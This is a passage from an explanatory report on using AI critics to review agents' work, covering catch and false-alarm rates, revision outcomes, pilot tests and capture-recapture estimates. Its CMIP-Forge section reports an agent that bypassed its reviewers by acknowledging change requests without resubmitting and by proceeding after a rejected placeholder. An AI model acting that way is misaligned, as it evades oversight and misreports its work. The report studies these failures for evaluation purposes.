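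A critic that objected at random could produce similar figures. Suppose it sends back 75 of 100 analyses without reading them and then approves all the second attempts. Users reject 8 of the final results, including 6 that the critic had sent back. Counted in the same way, there are 77 errors, the critic catches 69 of them (90%), and 92% of the sessions succeed. The real critics were probably much better than this, but their headline figures don't show how much better.

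The success rate also depends on what users notice. If a user accepts an analysis that contains a wrong figure, the session counts as a success. A user might not discover a mistake in a five-year revenue projection for years.

Of the 351 catches, 337 were coding faults found by the code critic, including syntax errors, faulty logic and incorrect use of other software. Running the code or applying a simple test would reveal many faults of this kind. The system ran its code, so error messages may have contributed more than the critic's judgement to some of these catches.

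The output critic checked whether the finished analysis met the user's request, which is closer to reviewing a revenue projection. It caught 7 of the 48 remaining errors, or 15% (95% confidence interval: 7% to 27%). This figure may understate its ability, because users had rejected some of the other 41 results over preferences or requirements they hadn't mentioned, and no critic could have checked for those.

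Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that automated review can't do much better than 93% on such tasks. They didn't test a more capable output critic or give the existing one more information, so their data don't establish this limit.

The repeated attempts used 38.6% of the credits that customers spent on the 392 sessions. Most of that went to 109 sessions that each needed at least six extra attempts. Without labels for the rejected drafts, the company can't tell how much went to correcting errors and how much to revising drafts that the critic was wrong to reject.

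### The invoice trials

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a known answer. The task was to match nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's expense report and find a $40 discrepancy.

| | Correct | Trials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent without critics | 6 | 10 | 31–83% |
| The full system | 18 | 20 | 70–97% |

The single agent expressed high confidence in all ten trials, including the four it got wrong. The full system was more accurate, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. If the two were equally accurate, the full system would still lead by at least this much about 8% of the time by chance.

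All 30 trials used the same nine invoices, so they measure how consistently each system handles one task. More trials of that task would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how the systems do on other invoices. Thirty different sets of invoices would have been much more informative. The full system also had planners and specialised agents for writing code, and the researchers didn't run it with the critics turned off, so the critics may be only partly responsible for its results.

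In one session on this task, the code critic usefully flagged that the extracted data had no invoice numbers for a healthcare supplier, no dates for a telecoms supplier and no totals for a cloud supplier. Without these catches, the system would have matched incomplete data and produced a plausible result. The first fault took four attempts to fix, and each of the others took two. A few lines of ordinary code that check for empty fields would have found all three.

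The researchers also tested self-review in five trials where a single agent had found the right answer. When asked to verify its work, the agent switched to a wrong answer in three of them. This agrees with the earlier finding by Huang, Chen and colleagues that review can lead models to abandon correct answers. But because all five answers were right to begin with, the experiment doesn't show how often self-review would correct a wrong one.

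### Claude reviewing GPT's research reports

No test can settle whether a research report is thorough or well organised, so evaluating a critic of such reports requires another standard. Critique is the mode of Microsoft's Researcher agent in which Claude reviews a report by GPT. Microsoft's figures for Critique rely on criteria that experts wrote.

The criteria come from *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, based on real requests to Perplexity's research agent. According to Harvard, 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write an average of 39 criteria per task. For each task, one expert drafted the criteria, a second refined them, and two more checked them. If the system they were testing could easily score above 90%, they treated the task as too easy or the criteria as too lenient. The criteria cover factual accuracy, breadth and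 depth, presentation, and citations.

The 7.0-point lead gauravanand reports is over the best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. This is a relative lead of 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison doesn't include a matching score for Researcher without Critique, because Microsoft took all the other scores from the DRACO paper. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes the result as a lead over "single-model approaches", but the products also use different models to write the report and may search for sources differently.

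Microsoft says Critique improves drafts as well as checking them, so even a fair test on DRACO wouldn't measure how many errors the critic caught. A report could gain points because Claude added a missing topic, even if Claude left a false statement in place. Microsoft reported the largest improvement in breadth and depth of analysis (3.33 points), followed by presentation (3.04) and factual accuracy (2.58). This order would fit a critic that works partly as an editor.

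The overall score may be the right measure for a team that wants better reports, but a team that wants to know whether it can rely on a report's figures would need to count the false statements before and after review, including any the critic introduced.

### Anthropic's code review

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a process in which AI models do most of the reviewing. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%.

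The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, reverts would rise from 20 to 24 if the rate fell from 2% of 1,000 monthly changes to 1.2% of 2,000. But a lower rate during such rapid growth is a good result for the process as a whole.

A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. The author proposes the change, and a required set of automated tests must pass.
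3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the change.
4. A classifier judges the risk and decides whether no one, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always require a person.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the code, with the change included.
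6. Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does. The team releases it gradually and can quickly turn off a feature or undo a change.

The lower revert rate reflects all of these steps and any improvement in the models that write the code. The introduction of AI review is unlikely to explain it, because Anthropic was already running its review system on nearly every proposed change in March, three months before the period began (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 2026). Later improvements to the review system could have contributed.

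The revert rate can also fall even if errors don't. The team can respond to a bug by turning off the feature or releasing a fix instead of reverting the change. If it did so more often, the revert rate would reflect fewer of the errors.

*The 80% Threshold* (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of bugs that had reached users, which found that AI review on its own would have caught about 33% of them. This evidence is useful because the bugs were natural and had got past the checks in place at the time. Catching a third of them would be a real improvement, but the figure comes without a false alarm rate.

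According to daily.dev, AI review raised the share of changes that received substantive comments from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The increase in comments doesn't show that the comments were right. The low rate of findings marked incorrect is encouraging, and the voting step may have removed many bad findings before engineers saw them, but engineers can also ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

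InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also reports problems with the process. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and one reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to the developer paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Paddo also points out that all the AI reviewers in the process are Claude models. The figures therefore can't show whether a reviewer built on another company's model would catch more.

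Anthropic could measure what AI review contributes by running it on every change but withholding its findings for a random sample of low-risk changes. If the team later had to fix more bugs in that sample than in comparable changes, the difference would be the effect of the review.

### Why the results differ

| Source | Errors under review | What the critic could use | Who decided what was wrong |
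|---|---|---|---|
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | Agents' own errors in finished code | The code, and tests the critic wrote | Hidden tests based on the developers' own |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues | Mostly coding faults in early attempts | The code, its results, and criteria set in advance | The critics, and then the users |
| gauravanand | Gaps and errors in draft reports | The draft and its sources | Experts' criteria for a good report |
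| Osmani, Lunt and Wang | Bugs in proposed changes | The code and test results | Engineers who reverted changes |

How many errors a critic catches probably depends heavily on when it sees the work. At Isotopes AI, the code critic reviewed early attempts, some of which had obvious gaps. The critics in the BOBA experiment reviewed code that its author had usually tested and considered finished. If a builder gives a specialist better tools for checking its own work, the critic's catch rate may fall because the easy errors are already fixed, even though the final results improve. A high catch rate can mean that the specialist leaves many easy errors in its work.

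The evidence available to the critic matters too. A critic with a list of required fields can easily notice that an invoice number is missing. The BOBA critics could run the code, but like its author, they had to work out what it should do. The developers' tests contained information that neither the critics nor the author had, which is why a single message based on those tests could help.

Catching planted errors is a different task from catching a specialist's own errors. Someone who plants an error usually changes one detail in otherwise consistent work, so the error may contradict something nearby. A specialist's own error can be consistent with everything else in the work, because the specialist built the rest on the same misunderstanding. CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, though people had already noticed the natural ones. But Song's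 experiment showed that planted errors aren't always easy to catch.

The same critic can score differently depending on who or what decides which work is wrong. Hidden tests may reject acceptable work, which makes a critic that approves it look too lenient. If the critic's own objections define the errors, none of them can count as a false alarm. Users and engineers judge more independently, but they count only the errors they notice.

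An unsupported growth rate in a revenue projection is more like the errors in the BOBA experiment than like a missing invoice number, because the formulas work, every cell contains a figure, and the specialist has no sign that anything is wrong. A critic that reads only the workbook may therefore do little better than guess. Records of how fast similar companies grew would give it information that isn't in the workbook, much as the developers' tests provided information that wasn't in the code.

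The team shouldn't count an objection as a catch just because the specialist then lowers its projection, since the original figure may have been sound.

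## What happens after the critic objects

A correct objection improves a projection only if the specialist makes the right change. The specialist may instead ignore the objection, or replace one unsupported growth rate with another.

### Four outcomes and the condition for a net gain

Every objection has one of four outcomes:

| | Sound afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | Error repaired | Error left in place |
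| **Sound before** | Sound work left alone | Sound work spoiled |

Changing a wrong figure to a different wrong figure counts as leaving the error in place.

Only repairs and spoiled work change the number of sound projections. Repairs depend on how much of the work is wrong, how much of that the critic catches, and how often the specialist then fixes it. Spoiled work depends on how much is sound, how much of that the critic flags, and how often the specialist then ruins it. So:

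net gain = share wrong × catch rate × chance of repair − share sound × false alarm rate × chance of spoiling

The critic in the opening examples catches 70% of wrong projections and flags 20% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projections are wrong, it catches 70 errors and flags 180 sound projections. If the specialist then repairs half of the caught errors and spoils one in ten of the flagged sound projections, it repairs 35 and spoils 18, which leaves 917 sound projections instead of 900.

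If a better specialist gets only 20 of 1,000 projections wrong and the four rates stay the same, the critic catches 14 of the errors and the specialist repairs 7 of them. But the critic also flags 196 sound projections, and the specialist spoils about 20 of those. Review then leaves the team with about 13 fewer sound projections than it started with.

Setting the net gain to zero gives the share of wrong work at which review breaks even:

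break-even share = (false alarm rate × chance of spoiling) / (catch rate × chance of repair + false alarm rate × chance of spoiling)

The break-even error rate here is 0.02 / (0.35 + 0.02), or 5.4%. The formula treats spoiling a correct projection as equal in harm to leaving a wrong one unrepaired. If spoiling one does twice as much harm, the 18 spoiled projections in the first example count as 36, slightly more than the 35 repairs.

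*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case where revision lowered accuracy even though the model was much more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a correct one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 school maths questions correctly, then reconsidered every answer without outside help. It fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) but spoiled 31 of the correct ones (2.5%), a net loss of four. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

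Newer models also introduce errors when they review answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator matter to a research recommendation. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 10. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict, while an agent was still working, whether the agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that if one failed case and one successful case were picked at random, it had a 94% chance of giving the failed case the higher risk score. Guessing would have a 50% chance.

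When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task. The table shows the share of 100 questions each agent answered correctly, averaged over repeated runs. Each question required combining facts from several documents.

| Agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
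| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

With undo and retry, the same critic lowered MiniMax's score by 26 percentage points and left GLM's unchanged. Even at the best of six risk thresholds for stepping in, Qwen scored 3 points lower than it did without a critic. At the standard threshold, Qwen answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% when the system interrupted it equally often at random.

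Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the result depends less on the critic's accuracy than on how the agent reacts to an interruption. On these questions, every spoiled answer they identified came from a run in which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked which star of the television series "Roseanne" is in the film "Scream 2", Qwen had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted and the agent started a search. The critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

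With the critic, MiniMax gave no answer to 46.1% of questions, compared with 3.3% without it. Much of its loss therefore came from failing to finish, and saving the agent's first answer might have prevented some of it.

The warning also didn't identify an error. It contained only a statement that the action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider, so these results are mainly evidence about vague objections. In another test, the agent's own model wrote a more detailed message, which raised Qwen's accuracy from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

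The paper reports a drop in MiniMax's accuracy, but its breakdown of the results doesn't fit that drop. The breakdown counts 61 repaired tasks and 62 spoiled ones across two sets of tasks, which would leave accuracy almost unchanged. The drop is better evidence than the breakdown because it is large and appeared in every run.

A high AUROC may also show only that a critic recognises hard tasks. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 2,840 runs by coding agents. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the agent's work reached about 0.62.

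A critic that mainly recognises hard tasks will often tell an agent to retry a task it can't complete. Shi and Assunção recommend stopping or asking a person when the task is too hard, switching to a stronger model when the current one is too weak, and retrying when the run was unlucky. They didn't examine the critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained, so retrying tasks that are too hard is only a possible explanation for that critic's poor results.

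### A pilot before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues suggest running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. The builder then calculates two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failed tasks that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. Each rate combines the critic's accuracy with the agent's response, so there is no need to measure those separately. The critic is worth deploying if the agent's failure rate without it is comfortably above this threshold:

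threshold = disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

In a 50-task pilot in a simulated household, Qwen failed 89% of the time. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. Qwen's failure rate was above that, so the test predicted that warnings would help. In the full evaluation of 202 tasks, warnings raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

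A pilot of this size is better at detecting serious harm than at confirming a small gain. The published rates correspond to about 16 repaired and 9 spoiled tasks in 150 runs. If the critic had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. A loss of 26 percentage points would be easier to detect, because it would mean 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks.

The pilot should also include a second run without the critic, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes across repeated runs of older coding agents to such run-to-run differences. Without the second run, a builder would wrongly attribute these differences to the critic.

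If the critic disrupts more than it repairs, Vasudev and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish two attempts and choosing the better one. On the document questions, always choosing the better attempt would have added 7 to 11 points, while interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8. But their critic chose correctly in only 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, so they haven't shown that a real critic can achieve the larger gain.

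### What a more capable reviewer improves

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, recorded the outcome of every objection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems once each and got 52 right. Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B then each reviewed those solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and revised its answer once.

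| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Correct answers rejected, of 52 | Repaired | Spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Self-review caught the most errors, but review by gpt-oss-20b led to more repairs. The clearest difference was that self-review rejected 18 correct answers and gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. When Gemini changed its answer, the change corrected an error in 9 of 35 cases after self-review and 12 of 24 after review by gpt-oss-20b, but this difference could be due to chance. Review by Llama changed nothing and roughly doubled the cost.

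Tanveer attributes the better choice of rejections to the reviewer's capability, but gpt-oss-20b also comes from a different developer than Gemini, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The 12-point gain over no review is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point difference between gpt-oss-20b and self-review could be.

In one problem, Gemini correctly answered 17 after counting 17 sets of three points that each defined a circle. When it reviewed its solution, it objected that some of the circles might be the same, and it cited the nine-point circle, a real result about triangles, to argue that the number must be smaller. The objection was specific and sounded expert, but it was wrong, and Gemini changed its answer to 7.

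Gemini changed its answer after only 3 of the 18 mistaken objections, and all 3 new answers were wrong. It kept the other 15 answers, so self-review looked safer than it was. If Gemini had changed all 18 answers to wrong ones, its final score would have been 43, below the 52 it scored without review.

Self-review could also lower the accuracy of a better specialist. It corrected 9 of 48 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 52 correct ones. If those rates stayed the same for a specialist that got 90 of 100 problems right, self-review would correct about 2 answers and spoil about 5.

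Even after a model recognises that an answer may be wrong, its next answer is often wrong too. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied 14 combinations of model, task and method, in which models debated or reviewed their own work. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time.

### Correct objections that change nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of one model on 4,181 competition maths problems. One was a pipeline in which one agent planned, another solved the problem and a third reviewed the answer. The other was a group discussion in which three agents worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it.

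| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that were right | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful objections that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more often right, but the solver usually kept its answer. This also protected correct answers from mistaken objections. If the solver changed its answer more readily after every objection, it would therefore fix more errors but also lose more correct answers. The group discussion solved more problems overall in this experiment, but it used about 50% more tokens, and the two designs differed in more than how they handled criticism.

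Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered the share of problems solved from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge an objection and still submit the same answer. Putting the criticism into the text the solver was working from raised the share to 86.3%.

The chance of repair also depends on the specialist's ability. In a writing experiment from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), larger models followed the same criticism more closely and improved their drafts more. A team that switches to a cheaper specialist should measure the chance of repair again, even if it keeps the same critic.

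### Two critics agree on a false criticism

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses climate data. The agent writes and runs code, then sends the code, charts and summary statistics to two reviewers, which were Claude and GPT models in the published analyses.

The reviewers sometimes helped. In one analysis, the agent ranked climate models partly by whether their El Niño variations happened at the same time as the real ones, though these models aren't designed to reproduce the dates of particular events. After a review, the agent switched to a measure that ignored timing.

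But the reviewers also invented physical rules that sounded plausible. When both reviewers made the same false criticism, the agent changed correct code and introduced errors. Instructing the agent to reject criticism that contradicted the measured results didn't reliably prevent this. Pantiukhin and colleagues don't say how often it happened.

Because models from different developers often share misconceptions, an agent shouldn't treat agreement between two critics as proof.

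The agent also bypassed the reviewers. In four of the seven published analyses, it acknowledged a request for changes but never resubmitted the corrected code. In another, it submitted a placeholder instead of the real code and went on to its final answer even though both reviewers had rejected the placeholder. Ordinary code could have prevented this by blocking the release of any analysis with an open objection.

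Pantiukhin and colleagues have proposed three safeguards but haven't yet built them. Reviewers would have to supply evidence that someone can check, such as a calculated value. Software would flag any revision that moved a result far outside its normal range. A separate agent would settle disputes by running small experiments.

### Deciding what an objection can do

A critic's evidence protects sound work only if something checks that evidence. Ali tested a narrow rule that let a reviewer replace a choice only after code had confirmed a violation. The rule prevented harmful replacements but also blocked some useful ones. On 96 policy tasks where a Qwen model made its own proposals, letting the reviewer replace any proposal repaired 2 and spoiled 7, while the narrow rule repaired 1 and spoiled none. With a Mistral model, unrestricted review repaired 6 and spoiled 4, while the narrow rule changed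 no outcome.

Before the specialist sees an objection to a revenue projection, code can confirm that the figures in the objection match the accounts. Asking for a longer explanation isn't a substitute for this check. When Ali required reviewers to include one more figure in their reports, one model recommended the best option less often and the other more often.

**A rebuttal** lets the specialist defend sound work. *DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific papers in which an author agent answers each criticism with evidence from the paper under review. After at most three rounds, the system drops criticisms that lack support.

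The specialist should record its evidence before it reads the objection. Bui (2026) tested this in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, using five Gemini models and 20 draft reports and calculations. Fifteen sound drafts received mistaken criticism, and five flawed drafts received valid criticism.

| When the agent recorded its claims and confidence | Sound drafts spoiled, of 75 | Flawed drafts fixed, of 25 |
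|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 | 24 |
| After reading the criticism | 34 | 24 |
| Before reading the criticism | 9 | 23 |

Agents that wrote the record after reading the criticism tended to adopt the critic's view. In a separate test, telling agents to be stubborn helped them keep correct answers, but it also made them reject valid criticism more often.

In Bui's method, the agent also follows a rule for using the record:

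| | Vague objection | Specific objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident in the claim** | Keep the work and ask what is wrong | Check the point and revise only if the check finds an error |
| **Not confident** | Ask a question before editing | Fix that point and leave the rest |

A specialist that reports a 9% growth rate might record that it had read the signed contracts but hadn't checked for acquisitions. It could then defend its reading of the contracts and still accept an objection about an acquisition. The record doesn't help if the specialist was wrongly confident to begin with. In Bui's tests on financial questions, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and holding on to it lowered their accuracy. The mistaken criticism in those tests was also usually brief and gave no evidence, so a detailed false objection could be harder to resist.

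**The number of rounds** needs a limit because each round can spoil sound work. If each round spoils 2% of the sound projections, five rounds would spoil almost 10% unless later rounds repaired some. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their answers up to five times, and revisions after the first added almost no new information. A further round makes more sense if the specialist has found new evidence.

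**The original version** should stay available so that the team can reject a bad revision. It also lets the team compare three policies on past work: always keep the original, always accept the revision, or choose case by case. None of them is always best. Zhang tested a program that used information about the first answer to decide whether to request a revision:

| Model and task | Keep the original | Always revise | Choose case by case |
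|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On the second task, choosing case by case eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these comparisons exploratory because the records don't show that every test was independent of the data used to build the program.

### When to send a dispute to a person

If the critic and specialist still disagree, a person can decide, but people's time is expensive. Sending a projection to an analyst is worthwhile if:

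chance it is wrong × cost of a missed error > chance it is sound × cost of a needless review

Rearranging gives the threshold:

chance it is wrong > cost of a needless review / (cost of a needless review + cost of a missed error)

The cost of a missed error here means how much more it costs than an error the analyst catches. Suppose a needless review costs $100. With the critic and specialist from the first example, 28% of flagged projections and 4% of passed ones are wrong before any revision. The decision then depends on the cost of a missed error:

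| Cost of a missed error | Threshold | Review flagged projections? | Review passed projections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 33% | No | No |
| $1,900 | 5% | Yes | No |
| $9,900 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the only one where the critic's verdict affects whether an analyst should review a projection. When errors cost very little, no one should review any projections, even flagged ones. When errors cost a great deal, an analyst should review all of them. The calculation assumes that the analyst finds every error. If the analyst finds only 80% of errors, the threshold in the middle row rises from 5% to about 6%.

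The error rate among projections still in dispute after a rebuttal may be higher or lower than 28%, so the team should estimate it from past disputes rather than rely only on a model's stated confidence. Bui found that agents' confidence was much more accurate for a single requirement than for a whole piece of code, where one overlooked case makes the entire result wrong.

The critic shouldn't decide whether to escalate either. Ali told two reviewer models to escalate whenever they couldn't verify a comparison, but neither escalated in any of 288 reviews, even though both made many mistakes. A rule in ordinary code can instead send every unresolved objection above the threshold to an analyst, along with the original projection, the proposed revision and the evidence for each.

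## Testing a critic and keeping it useful

A team that has built a critic for revenue projections needs to know how many errors the critic catches, how often it objects to sound projections, and whether a cheaper method would work as well. A test set of about 100 past projections can give rough answers.

### A test set of 100 projections

| Group | Number | Where they come from | What they test |
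|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 30 | Projections that later results, users or analysts showed to be wrong | The catch rate on common failure modes |
| Seeded errors | 10 | Sound projections in which someone plants a rare fault, such as a wrong currency | Whether the check for a rare failure mode works at all |
| Suspicious but sound | 20 | Unusual projections with good evidence, such as fast growth backed by signed contracts | Whether the critic weighs evidence or objects to anything unusual |
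| Ordinary and sound | 40 | A random selection of the rest | The false alarm rate |

The team should set aside the natural errors for testing before it writes any checks. If it tests the critic on the same projections it used to find the failure modes, the result will overstate the critic's performance, because the checks were fitted to those cases. The team also shouldn't collect test errors from the critic's own catches, because that would leave out every error the critic misses.

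Seeded errors need their own row in the results. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues trace the idea of seeding to Mills at IBM, who in 1972 proposed planting faults in software to estimate how many real ones it contained. If testers found 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, they would conclude that they had found three quarters of the real faults, for a total of 40 real faults. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers had found only half of the real faults, there would be 60.

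The labels can be wrong too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three model judges' verdicts on software fixes with test results. A separate model re-examined 175 fixes that had passed the tests but that most of the judges had rejected, and it disagreed with the test result on 49% of them. That model may share the judges' mistakes, so a person should settle these disagreements. The person should also recheck some items where the critic and the label agree, because correcting labels only where they disagree can raise the critic's score but never lower it.

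Here are invented results for three methods. The repeat review uses the specialist's own model in a fresh session and costs about as much as the critic. The simple rule flags any growth rate more than 3 points above the company's recent average.

| | Items | Critic | Repeat review | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong year carried forward | 14 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Acquisition counted as growth | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
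| Mislabelled column | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| **All natural errors caught** | 30 | 24 | 15 | 14 |
| Wrong currency (seeded), caught | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Suspicious but sound, flagged | 20 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Ordinary and sound, flagged | 40 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The critic caught 80% of errors overall but only half of those involving acquisitions, so the next improvement should probably be a separate question about companies bought during the year. The rule does nearly as well as the critic on growth carried forward, but it can't read contracts, so it flags most of the sound projections that look suspicious.

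The critic flagged 10 of the 60 sound projections, a false alarm rate of 17%. That rate needs an adjustment because the team deliberately included many suspicious-looking cases. The critic flagged 30% of the sound projections that looked suspicious and 10% of the others. If only 5% of sound projections in ordinary work look suspicious, the false alarm rate there would be 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10%, or 11%.

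Without a critic there are no catches to count, so measuring whether the critic helps at all requires a pilot like the one described earlier, in which the specialist completes the same tasks with and without the critic. An analyst should grade both versions of the work without knowing which is which.

### What small samples allow

A critic that catches 24 of 30 errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but its true rate could be well above or below that. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives these ranges:

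| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75–84% |

The Clopper-Pearson method, which *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used to estimate how many labels in a dataset were wrong, gives a wider range of 61% to 92% for 24 of 30. By either method, catching 24 of 30 errors rules out a catch rate of 95% but does not distinguish 70% from 85%. The range is wider still for a single failure mode such as acquisition errors, where catching 5 of 10 is consistent with a catch rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

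Two critics are easier to compare when they are tested on the same errors, because only the errors that one caught and the other missed matter. Suppose a rival critic catches 18 of the 30, including 16 that the first critic also caught. The first critic then caught 8 errors that the rival missed, and the rival caught 2 that the first critic missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the first critic is probably better, but the team can't be sure. With three times as many errors and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 6, and equally good critics would produce one at least that uneven in only about 1 in 700 tests.

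Measuring a critic's false alarm rate requires a larger sample when the specialist rarely errs. If the critic flags 3 of 100 sound projections, its true false alarm rate could be from 1% to 8.5%. For a specialist that gets 20 of 1,000 projections wrong, that range means 10 to 83 false alarms, and the critic is far more useful at the lower end. For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which estimates how much online content breaks a platform's rules, bases its checking budget on the number of harmless items.

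### Estimating the errors nobody found

A test set measures how well a critic catches errors that someone has already found. To estimate how many errors remain in new work, software engineers borrowed a method called capture-recapture from biologists. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one critic finds 40 errors in a set of projections, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second critic found 20 of the first critic's 40 errors, or half. If it finds half of all errors, its 30 errors must be half of 60. In general:

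estimated total = found by the first × found by the second / found by both

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 have not been found. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with the same formula for two proofreaders.

The estimate is imprecise even when its assumptions hold. Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, giving 41 × 31 / 21 − 1, or 59.5. With the standard error that *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through for two automated searches, the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 70 errors. The critics have already found 50, so anywhere from zero to about 20 may remain.

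Someone has to confirm every finding before counting it. False alarms usually appear on only one list, so they make the overlap look too small and the estimated total too large. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If 5 of the findings on each critic's list were false alarms, the lists would hold 35 and 25 real errors, with 20 on both. The estimated total would fall to about 44, with 4 unfound instead of 10.

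### When both critics miss the same errors

The formula assumes that errors the first critic misses are no harder for the second to find than any others. This assumption often fails for AI critics because they miss the same errors.

Suppose the projections contain 60 errors that are fairly easy to find, and the two critics find 40 and 30 of them, with 20 in common. Suppose there are also 30 errors that neither critic can find, such as acquisitions mentioned only in a document that neither opened. The true total is 90, and 40 errors remain unfound. The 30 extra errors don't change the critics' lists, so the estimate is still 60 in total and 10 unfound, and no one could detect the mistake from the lists.

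El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this effect by simulating inspections of documents with 30 defects each. In the cases below, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The table gives the expected number found and the median of 1,000 Chapman estimates, rounded to whole defects.

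| Hard defects, of 30 | Found by the pair | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Really unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 18 |

The estimate became too low because the same defects were hard for both inspectors to find, even though they worked independently and had no blind spots of their own. As the hard defects increased, the estimate went from correct to 27% too low and then 53% too low, while the apparent number of remaining defects hardly changed.

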